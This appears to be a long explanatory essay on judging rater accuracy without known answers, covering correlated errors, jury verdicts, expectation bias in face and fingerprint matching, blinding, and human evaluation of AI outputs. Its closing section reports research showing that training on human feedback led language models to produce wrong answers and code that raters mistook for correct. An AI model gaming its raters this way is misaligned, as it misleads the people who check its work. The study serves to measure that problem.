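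The assumption that raters do better than chance is reasonable for most raters and questions, but it can fail when most people believe something false. It also failed in some of Zhang and Martinez's experiments. Seven language models judged answers to reasoning questions under three prompts, on an easier and a harder set of items. In seven of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, the model did no better than chance. All seven used the harder set and a prompt that withheld the reference answer. In these cases, estimates that relied on the assumption ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not.

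### When raters make the same mistakes

Conditional independence is a much bigger problem. Suppose the three raters from the first example share a misconception that makes all of them wrong on 10% of the items, and that they behave as before on the rest. They now agree more often: 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8% of the time for the three pairs. Putting these figures into the same formula gives:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
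|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| True accuracy | 81% | 72% | 63% |

The misconception made every rater less accurate but raised the estimated accuracies of raters 2 and 3. The raters always agree on the items they all get wrong, and the formula treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Collecting more items would only make the wrong estimates more precise. The error also can't be detected from the data, because the wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly.

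If only some of the raters share mistakes, the method can even rank the raters in the wrong order. Suppose rater 1 is right 70% of the time, rater 2 copies all of rater 1's answers, and rater 3 works alone and is right 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees with rater 3 on 66% of items. The formula gives raters 1 and 2 an estimated accuracy of 100% and rater 3 an estimated accuracy of 66%. Milder dependence has a similar but smaller effect. In the X-ray study, reader 2 appeared to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making related errors.

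Fingerprint examiners also tend to get the same pairs of prints wrong, so an estimate based only on their agreement would probably overstate their accuracy.

### How often are juries right?

Researchers have used agreement between judges and juries to estimate how often juries reach the right verdict. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel studied more than 3,500 American trials and asked the judges how they would have decided each case. In criminal trials that ended in a verdict, judge and jury agreed about 80% of the time. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues) found essentially the same rate almost 50 years later.

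Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, turns these rates into estimates of accuracy. One agreement rate can't reveal two separate accuracies, so he first assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. This gives:

accuracy = ½ [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

For the older trials, the result is 89%. For 290 trials from 2000–2001, in which judge and jury agreed 77% of the time, it is 87%. (An accuracy of 13% would produce the same agreement, so Spencer also assumes that juries are right more often than not.)

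Spencer argues that these figures are probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so the same misleading testimony can fool both. The jury's accuracy in the newer trials would be 82% if this raised their agreement by 6.5 percentage points, and 76% if it raised it by 13.7 points. The estimate is also too high if judges are more accurate than juries, which Spencer considers plausible because judges have more experience and sometimes see more evidence. If juries are more accurate than judges, the estimate could be too low.

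Judge and jury can also make mistakes on the same cases because some cases are harder than others, even when no witness misleads them both. In part of the older data, they agreed in 614 of 675 cases where the judge thought the evidence was clear, but in only 307 of 516 that the judge thought were close. Spencer's formula gives accuracies of 95% for the clear cases and 72% for the close ones, or 85% on average. The formula gives 87% when applied to all the cases together, because it ignores that judge and jury find the same cases hard.

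To estimate wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, Spencer needed more than the verdicts, so for the newer trials he also used the judges' and jurors' ratings of how strongly the evidence favoured each side. Using one of his models, he estimated that 72% of the defendants were guilty, and that juries acquitted 14% of the guilty defendants (standard error 3 points) and convicted 25% of those who were not guilty (standard error 7 points). On those estimates, about 10% of all verdicts were wrongful acquittals and about 7% were wrongful convictions, even though an innocent defendant was more likely than a guilty one to get the wrong verdict.

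Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair used the Hui–Walter method on the older trials instead. They used the burglary and car theft trials as the two sets of cases, and assumed that neither judges' nor juries' error rates differed between the two crimes. According to Spencer, Pamela Vacek showed in 1985 that this method also overstates accuracy when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

It is also unclear what "guilty" means in these models, which sort the cases into the two hidden groups that best explain the pattern of answers. If judges and juries both acquit whenever the evidence is weak, some defendants who committed the crime will end up in the "not guilty" group. The estimates would then partly measure how well juries judge the strength of the evidence, rather than whether they convict the right people. The 290 trials were also not a random sample. They came from four places, and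 the researchers chose two of those because juries there often failed to reach a verdict.

### Modelling the shared mistakes

One way to handle dependence between raters is to model it. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that raters fall into groups, each of which relies on a hidden source of information. For example, the raters in one group might all have learned from the same textbook. The sources' errors are independent, but raters who share a source tend to repeat its errors.

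Such groups can be detected in the data. For four independent raters, the q values from the first example satisfy q₁₂ × q₃₄ = q₁₄ × q₂₃, because both sides are the product of the same four terms. If raters 1 and 2 share a source and the others don't, q₁₂ is too large and the two sides differ. Jaffe and colleagues use the equivalent relationship between covariances to identify these groups. They tested the method on computer programs that look for mutations in DNA. The groups they found without the right answers were similar to those they found with them.

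This method works only if the raters rely on different sources. If they all learned from the same textbook and each misremembers it independently, their answers look exactly like those of independent raters. The method then measures how faithfully each rater reproduces the textbook, including its mistakes.

Asking one rater the same question repeatedly creates a similar problem. Developers often ask a language model to judge an item several times and combine the answers. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 such judgements, ten for each item, and compared them with human labels. If ρ is the correlation between repeated answers to the same item, then N answers are worth this many independent ones:

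N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

On the easier set of items, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of answers would be worth only 1.25 independent ones.

A standard statistical model that treated a language model's ten answers to each item as independent underestimated the total error rate (the sum of the false positive and false negative rates) in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and set of items. Its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the figure calculated from the human labels. The language models tended to give the same answer to an item all ten times, and the statistical model treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy.

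Zhang and Martinez's alternative gives each item its own probability of a "yes" and adds a parameter for how similar the repeated answers are. Its intervals for the false positive rate contained the human-label figure in 19 of 21 combinations on the easier set, but in only 12 of 21 on the harder one. Most of the failures came from combinations in which the language models did no better than chance. The intervals represented the uncertainty better than the standard model's did, but they were often too wide to be of much use. On the easier set, they were about twelve times as wide as the standard model's and covered, on average, more than half the range from 0% to 100%.

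### Checking a few items

Researchers can test whether raters' mistakes coincide if they can find the right answers to even a small sample of items. In the example of the shared misconception, rater 1 is wrong on 19% of items and rater 2 on 28%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of items, or 11 out of 200. The true figure is about 12%, or 24 out of 200, a large enough difference to notice. The answers must come from outside the group, because a checker with the same misconception would mark the shared mistakes as correct.

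Checked items also solve the problem of label switching, since they show whether raters are better than chance. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the human labels for 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the combinations where the language models were better than chance. That drop somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because they chose checked items with the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the whole set. The labels did not improve judgements about individual unchecked items. Knowing the right answer for one item doesn't help much with another if the rater can barely tell correct from incorrect.

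### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Researchers who don't want to assume anything about shared mistakes can calculate a range of possible values, but the range is useless without outside information. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if raters' mistakes can be related in any way, their answers are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the answers might have nothing to do with the truth. Assuming that positive items get at least as many "yes" answers as negative ones doesn't help, because both might get the same number.

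The range narrows if a test with known answers has shown that a rater's sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b. If the rater says "yes" to a share m of the items, the prevalence must lie between these limits:

(m + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ m / a

The upper limit holds because the rater says "yes" to at least a share *a* of the positive items. The lower limit follows from the same reasoning about negative items.

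Chen and colleagues applied this to three older language models that had labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of them toxic. Its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%, so between 46.8% and 74.4% of the responses were toxic. Experts had put the figure at 65%. Adding the labels from the other two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, didn't narrow this range. Recording only how many of the three models had labelled each response toxic widened it to between 30.8% and 78.8%, because a vote count gives the least accurate model as much weight as the most accurate one.

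The same approach can put limits on a rater's error rates when the reference labels are themselves unreliable. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, uses the example of a rapid COVID-19 test. In the manufacturer's study, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR detected. But PCR misses some infections too, and Obradović assumes that it detects 90% of them and never gives a false positive. If the rapid test missed every infection that PCR missed, it would detect only 0.9 × 84.6% = 76.1% of all infections, a false negative rate of 23.9%. It probably caught some of them, but so few people tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR that its false negative rate can't have been below 20%, apart from sampling error. Even this lower limit is well above the published 15.4%, which leaves out the infections that both tests missed.

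## Do prior expectations change how similar two things seem?

Raters can make the same mistake because someone has told them all what to expect. For example, a fingerprint examiner may know that the suspect has confessed, and a border officer may see a computer's verdict on a traveller's face before looking at the face. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) list knowledge of the crime and pressure from detectives among the influences on forensic experts. Psychologists have tested whether such knowledge changes how alike two faces or two fingerprints seem. The results are hard to interpret, partly because it isn't obvious what a similarity rating measures.

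### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means little until one says in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Any two things share endlessly many properties (a teapot and a cathedral are both heavier than a feather and smaller than the moon), so counting shared properties doesn't show how similar they are.

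Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) showed that how similar two things seem depends on the other options available. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland drew attention to politics because it and Hungary were both communist, while Norway drew attention to geography because it and Sweden are both Nordic.

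The direction of the comparison also mattered. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky explained this with a formula in which shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

If people focus on the first thing named, α is larger than β. Suppose someone knows of six features that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and ten that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 6 − 5 − 0.2 = 0.8.

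In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner agreed with Goodman that things are similar only in particular respects, but argued that the act of comparing supplies those respects. People line up the parts of two things, and the way the parts correspond determines which properties count. In their experiments, people described an ambiguous drawing differently depending on which drawing they compared it with. If they are right, similarity ratings aren't arbitrary, because people comparing the same two things will tend to settle on the same respects. But anything that changes how a person lines up the parts could also change the rating.

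Prior expectations could change how similar two faces seem. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, found a strong link between how similar two faces look and how accurately people judge whether they show the same person. When the faces belonged to different people, some features looked much more alike than others. A rater who expects a match might concentrate on the features that look alike.

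There is no correct answer to how alike two photographs look, so researchers can't show that an expectation causes errors just by finding that it changes similarity ratings. They must also have raters decide something with a known answer, such as whether the photographs show the same person.

### Family resemblance

Bressan and Dal Martello (2002), in *Talis Pater, Talis Filius*, asked 100 men and 100 women to rate the facial resemblance between a child and an adult in photographs. They told some raters the truth about whether the two were related, misled others and gave the rest no information. The main predictor of reported resemblance was whether raters believed the two were parent and child.

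Bressan and Kramer (2015), in *Human kin detection*, note that people across cultures passionately claim that a baby resembles the mother's spouse. Bressan and Dal Martello attribute such remarks mainly to a general bias in how people test hypotheses, rather than to a wish to please or reassure the father, because the raters in the experiment were judging strangers and had nobody to please. In the same experiment, raters of both sexes generally found children more similar to women than to men, but men who believed that the pair were parent and child saw equal resemblance to alleged mothers and alleged fathers.

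Oda and colleagues repeated the experiment with Japanese faces and raters in *Effects of belief in genetic relatedness on resemblance judgments by Japanese raters* (2005). Belief again had a strong effect, but they report that the bias went in a different direction. Researchers therefore couldn't safely use the effect measured in one population to correct ratings from another.

The effect also occurs outside families. *A Biased Opinion* cites an experiment by Charman, Gregory and Carlucci in which people saw more similarity between a suspect and a facial composite (a picture of the culprit built from a witness's description) if they had been led to believe the suspect was guilty.

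Similarity ratings can be informative when raters see only the faces. Maloney and Dal Martello (2006), in *Kin recognition and the perceived facial similarity of children*, had one group rate the similarity of pairs of children without telling them that half the pairs were siblings. A second group had to say which pairs were siblings. The researchers calculated that someone using only the first group's ratings could pick out the siblings as well as the second group had by looking at the faces. The average rating of a pair was an almost perfect linear predictor of the log-odds that the children were siblings (R² = 0.96). That figure is for averages, so any one person's ratings may have been much less accurate.

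The similarity ratings did not depend on whether the two children differed in age or sex. Maloney and Dal Martello conclude that the perceived similarity of children's faces is little more than an estimate of how likely the children are to be close relatives.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so evidence that multiplies the odds of kinship by ten adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If a similarity rating is really an estimate of kinship, telling raters that two people are related should raise the rating, because that is relevant evidence. Raters in the earlier experiment may therefore have been sensibly answering a question about kinship, although the researchers had asked about faces. But the ratings would also have risen if raters who believed two people were related looked for resemblances and found them.

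### Faces labelled "same" or "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how expectations affect people's judgements of whether two faces belong to the same person, using pairs for which the correct answer was known. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 pairs of faces chosen to be difficult. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 ("absolutely certain these are different people") to 3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person"), with 0 for "not sure". The booklet also had two easy pairs of celebrity faces, and the researchers excluded 33 volunteers who got these wrong.

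Of the remaining 343, 120 saw the faces without any label. The others saw a label on each pair, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. The researchers told 120 of them that a person had chosen the labels and 103 that a computer had. In fact, each pair had the label "same" in half of these booklets and "different" in the other half, so the labels were right half the time and carried no information.

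The table counts a rating of 1 or more as the answer "same". The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | No label | Label "same" | Label "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Correct overall | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) | 1.24 (1.09 to 1.38) | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.53) |
| Criterion | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) |

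The labels changed people's answers but barely affected overall accuracy, because a label that raised accuracy on matching pairs lowered it on non-matching pairs. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, volunteers were right 77.5% of the time with a correct label and 70.5% with a wrong one.

The labels had about the same effect whether they supposedly came from a person or a computer. Before the test, 18% of the volunteers in the human-label group said they did not trust a human to identify a person, while only 8% of the computer-label group said they did not trust a computer to do so. Yet the false positive rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with the label "same" than with "different" in the human-label group, and 8.7 points higher in the computer-label group.

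The average rating of a pair was only 0.39 points higher with the label "same" than with "different", and the difference was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs. Howard and colleagues therefore overstate the typical change when they write that the labels shifted judgements "by a full step along the response scale". The full step comes from comparing cut-offs in the middle of the scale. When only ratings of 1 or more counted as "same", volunteers who saw the label "same" leaned towards a match about as much as volunteers who saw "different" did when "not sure" also counted. Only the "not sure" answers lie between those two cut-offs, so the labels could produce this full-step difference without moving most ratings by a whole point.

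The researchers also conclude that the labels did not affect how well volunteers could tell the pairs apart, because the intervals for d′ overlap. But overlapping intervals don't show that two values are equal. If the two estimates were independent, d′ could have been up to about 0.35 lower with the label "same" than with "different". The area under the ROC curve is better evidence for their conclusion, because it uses all seven points of the scale and varied by less than 0.02 between conditions.

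They were responding to Fysh and Bindemann (2018), who had suggested in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments, each with 30 students. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 did not match, to reflect how rare impostors are at passport control. The labels were right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20%, and read "unresolved" on the other 20%.

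In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. Their accuracy still fell when the label was wrong, from 81% to 72% on matching pairs and from 69% to 61% on non-matching pairs. In the second experiment, the researchers told students that most labels were correct and asked them to check each pair carefully. The drop was larger, from 85% to 66% on matching pairs and from 70% to 48% on non-matching pairs.

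In the third experiment, the researchers built trust in the labels by including no wrong ones until the last of three blocks. In that block, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on matching pairs and by 39 points on non-matching pairs. The second figure is imprecise because each student saw only one non-matching pair with a wrong label, which gave 30 answers in total.

### Fingerprint examiners who know the context

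Students and volunteers may be easier to sway than professionals. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without being told when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study or the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

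A colleague then handed each expert their old pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. The experts were told to ignore this and judge only the prints. One expert again declared a match, three declared a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

With only five experts, the share who would change their minds could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The experiment also had no comparison group of experts who saw their old prints again without the story. However, when Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners after seven months, the examiners changed only 11% of their identifications. If each of the five experts had the same 11% chance of changing, four or more would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the result, even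 allowing for the longer gap between the five experts' judgements.

The story was also unusually strong, because an expert who believed it had good reason to think the prints did not match, whatever they looked like. Dror later tested six experts on 48 comparisons they had judged before, using more ordinary context such as a confession. Four of the experts changed at least one decision, but only six decisions changed in total (12.5%). Ulery's examiners changed their answers at a similar rate without any added context. The changes in Dror's test were most common when the comparison was difficult or the expert had extra information about the case.

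Dror and colleagues had found a similar pattern in students, who were more likely to declare a match when the fingerprints came with an emotional story. The story had little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly differed. Expectations seem to matter most when the prints are ambiguous.

### Did the faces look different?

Because the labels moved the criterion and left d′ about the same, Howard and colleagues conclude that the volunteers' bias arose "at higher levels of decision making". Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, argue that this kind of inference is invalid.

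Their main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Suppose a person has to say whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The length that the person perceives varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Without a bias, the person answers "long" whenever the line looks longer than 6 cm. Outward tails might affect the answers in either of two ways:

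| | The person answers "long" more readily | Both lines look 0.8 cm longer |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived length of the long line | 7.0 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Average perceived length of the short line | 5.0 cm | 5.8 cm |
| Length above which the person answers "long" | 5.2 cm | 6.0 cm |
| Hit rate | 93% | 93% |
| False alarm rate | 43% | 43% |
| d′ | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| c | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The two columns give identical results, although the lines look different to the person only in the second column. The measure c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the cut-off, so it changes by the same amount whether the cut-off moves down or both curves move up.

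An exception is a task where a bias in perception can shift only one of the curves, such as judging whether there was a faint flash or nothing. A bias that makes flashes look brighter but doesn't affect the trials without a flash changes d′. In a face-matching test, however, every trial shows two faces, so the label "same" could make both matching and non-matching pairs look more alike. The results of Howard and colleagues are therefore consistent with a change in perception as well as a change in decisions. A rating scale doesn't resolve this, because people who give higher ratings could have a stronger impression of similarity or could be giving the same impression a higher rating.

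Separating the two requires a different experiment, such as one that swaps the buttons for the two answers. A person who prefers the left-hand button will then favour the opposite answer, while someone who sees the picture as tilted will keep reporting a tilt. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* describes experiments that combined this method with a second task. About half the participants had biases that seemed to come only from perception, and most of the rest had biases from both perception and decisions. On average, the perceptual biases were about three times as large as the decisional ones. The experiments measured people's existing biases in a simple visual task, so the proportions may not apply to biases that a label induces. But they show that a consistent leaning towards one answer need not come from the decision.

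The error rates are the same either way, so the distinction doesn't matter for predicting errors. It matters more for preventing them. Asking people to be stricter could offset a lax criterion, but it wouldn't stop two faces from looking alike. Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment shows that telling people to ignore a label is not enough.

### When is it a mistake to use a prior?

A prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence. Using one is often sensible, as when a border officer who knows that impostors are rare sets a strict criterion for calling someone an impostor. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine a prior with evidence:

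odds after the evidence = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

By this standard, the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment made only a small mistake. The labels were worthless, but nobody had told the volunteers, and their answers implied only slight trust in the labels. If a person thinks a label multiplies the odds of the answer it names by k, the best criterion is ln(k) / d′ lower with the label "same", and higher by the same amount with the label "different". The volunteers' two criteria were 0.22 apart and their d′ was about 1.3, which gives a k of about 1.15, the right amount of trust in a source that is correct 54% of the time.

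Fysh and Bindemann's students trusted the labels too little. A label that read "same" or "different" was right three times out of four, so it should have multiplied the odds of that answer by three. A rough calculation from the average results of the second experiment gives a k of only about 1.3, which would suit a source that is right 57% of the time. The labels still helped overall, as students were right about 79% of the time when the label gave an answer and about 74% when it read "unresolved". But the labels improved accuracy only on matching pairs, not on the non-matching pairs that passport checks are meant to catch.

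Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people better advice in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. In five experiments, participants first matched faces alone, and some then saw the decisions of a simulated face-recognition system. When the system was right more than 90% of the time, people became more accurate than they had been alone, but never as accurate as the system on its own. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that people usually find easy.

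Using a prior becomes a serious mistake when someone else counts the same information again. Suppose a fingerprint examiner knows about a witness's statement that makes the odds 4 to 1 that a suspect left a print. The resemblance between the prints is three times as likely if they came from the same finger as if they did not. The examiner correctly multiplies 4 by 3 to get odds of 12 to 1, a probability of 92%, and reports this to the court.

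The court has also heard the witness, so if it treats the examiner's 12 as the strength of the fingerprint evidence alone, it will count the witness's testimony twice. It will multiply 12 by the prior odds of 4 and get 48, or a probability of 98%. The chance that the suspect did not leave the print will then seem to be 1 in 49, when it should be 1 in 13, even though the examiner and the court each reasoned correctly from what they took the numbers to mean.

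The result is worse if the prints are evidence against a match. If the resemblance is half as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers, the examiner's odds are 4 × ½ = 2, which still favour a match. A court that multiplies this by 4 ends up with odds of 8, so the fingerprint evidence has doubled the court's odds when it should have halved them.

A second examiner can make the double counting worse. If two examiners each have independent evidence with a strength of 3, the correct odds are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. If both include the witness's statement in their verdicts, the court could get 4 × 12 × 12 = 576. The examiners would seem to confirm each other partly because both had heard about the same witness.

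Whether a rater should use a prior therefore depends on how the answer will be used. A border officer who alone decides whether to admit a traveller should use all the reliable information available. An examiner whose report others will combine with the rest of the evidence should base it only on the prints. A rater whose labels will be used to test the source of a hint should likewise ignore the hint, because following it would make the source look more accurate than it is.

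### Hiding information from raters

Few people could subtract a prior from their own judgement, so it is safer to keep the information from them, which is called blinding. An examiner who doesn't know about the witness's statement can't factor it into their judgement, and blind verification stops a second examiner from simply following the first. Carragher and Hancock cite evidence that averaging the independent judgements of people and face-recognition systems can be more accurate than either alone.

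Fingerprint examiners can't avoid all the information that might bias them, because they have to see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. Seeing it can affect how they judge the crime-scene print. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to say yes if they saw the print next to a non-matching one than if they saw it alone.

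Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a way round this for DNA evidence in 2008, which they called sequential unmasking. Applied to fingerprints, it works like this:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, and records its details and whether it is good enough to use.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The examiner receives any other information that the comparison requires, and records each change of mind and the reason for it.

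The record lets others see whether the examiner found a detail before or after learning where it ought to be.

Both methods have drawbacks. Somebody has to know the whole case and decide what to pass on, which is difficult in a small laboratory. It can be unclear which information is relevant. Knowing that a print came from galvanised metal may help an examiner interpret a distortion, but may also reveal something about the crime. A strict rule against revising the first record could cause examiners to miss real matches, since they sometimes notice a genuine detail only when they compare the prints.

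Blinding raters to the proportion of matches also makes their answers less accurate as final decisions. Suppose 80% of pairs match and a rater has a d′ of 1.68. A rater who doesn't know the proportion and uses a neutral criterion will be right 80% of the time, while one who knows it and adjusts the criterion accordingly will be right 86% of the time. Someone else can recover this benefit by combining the blind rater's answer with the proportion, but not if the answer is only "same" or "different". When the neutral rater answers "different", the odds of a match fall only from 4:1 to 1:1, so calling every pair a match would be just as accurate as following the rater. Blind raters should therefore report how strong the evidence seems, for instance on a rating scale.

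Blinding also cannot remove expectations that raters form from the work itself. If most of the suspects whose prints police send to a laboratory did leave the prints at the crime scene, examiners will come to expect matches even when they are told nothing about a case. A laboratory can weaken this expectation by mixing in pairs that it knows do not match, but its examiners then spend time on comparisons that do not help solve crimes.

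## How reliable are people who rate AI outputs?

Researchers can measure how often raters misjudge AI outputs when the right judgement is known, such as who or what wrote a text, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. For most other ratings, such as how helpful a piece of advice is, they can measure only how much raters agree with each other.

### Telling AI text from human text

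In early studies, people did little better than guess when they tried to tell AI writing from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that flag books as machine-written, cites research in which untrained readers could not tell human writing from text by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. In six other experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy.

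Experience with chatbots seems to matter more than training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had nine people read 60 non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half using the same titles. Five of the readers often used chatbots to write or edit, while the other four used them only for other things or not at all.

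| | Four readers who did not write with chatbots | Five who often did |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they called AI | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles they called AI | 52% | 3% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The first group could barely tell the two kinds of article apart but was nearly as confident as the second, so confidence was a poor guide to which readers to trust.

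The researchers found one excellent reader, who edited chatbot text every day, and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so the first reader's result is unlikely to have been luck. But five people are too few to show how well frequent chatbot users do in general.

These five readers then judged four more batches of 60 articles, in which the AI articles came from other models or had been rewritten to disguise their origin. Over all five batches, their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The majority never labelled a human article as AI, but with 150 human articles the true false positive rate could be as high as 2%.

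One of the five readers did much worse than the vote suggests. This reader caught 84 of the 90 AI articles in the first three batches, or 93%, but only five of the 60 in the last two, which came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. Russell and colleagues explain that the reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. An error rate measured on the first three batches would have been badly wrong for the last two. The AI articles all came from 2024 models, so the other four readers' error rates may not hold for today's models either.

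*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-made text, images or voices. It concludes that people in general are not reliably better than chance. Only eight of its 34 accuracy estimates were significantly above 50%, including two of the 24 for text.

But these counts understate how accurate some people can be, because Ramos treated each rater as a single observation, no matter how many items they judged. In one study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the study isn't among the eight. The review is stronger evidence that accuracy varies widely, from 28% to 100%, than that people are guessing.

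Raters sometimes score well below chance. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, using real user messages and versions rewritten by language models. They asked seven people to pick the real message from pairs containing one of each. The raters were right only 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed a filter for naturalness, and 36% when it had failed.

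The paper concludes that the seven could not tell the rewrites from real messages, but in that case they should have been right about half the time. They were right 29% of the time, which is a d′ of about −0.8 by the formula for forced-choice tasks. Unless the result was luck, they noticed a difference but misread what it meant, and looking harder would not correct that mistake. Russell and colleagues found similar misreadings among their less experienced readers, who took any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences.

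### Checking answers

Recognising AI text is a different task from judging whether it is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 undergraduates, who had passed a test of mathematics and English reading, could judge a language model's answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. Each student saw eight problems with only the model's answer and eight others with its explanation as well.

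The students misjudged 16.4% of the answers without explanations and 19.1% of those with them. According to the paper, explanations slightly reduced accuracy, but the difference is only four judgements out of 152 of each kind. A rough 95% interval for the effect of explanations on accuracy runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6, so they may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

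The error rates also depend on how the researchers chose the problems. Half the answers were wrong, and half were ones that automated judges had misjudged when given the answer alone. The students would probably have had a different error rate on a random sample of the model's answers.

The same explanations raised the automated judges' accuracy from 55% to 85%. Those judges had to respond without first working through the problem. The students could check an answer for themselves, so the explanations helped them less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that explanations are most useful when they contain something the rater would not otherwise know. Such a rater is also the least likely to notice that an explanation is false.

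### Answers trained to win approval

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards correct answers if raters recognise them, but also wrong answers that raters mistake for correct ones.

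Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes raters' mistakes more common. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid raters more for correct judgements, and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

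They used two reward models for the stories, one that predicted people's judgements of arguments about such stories and one that predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which was roughly how the students checked them.

| | Error rate before training | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
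|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
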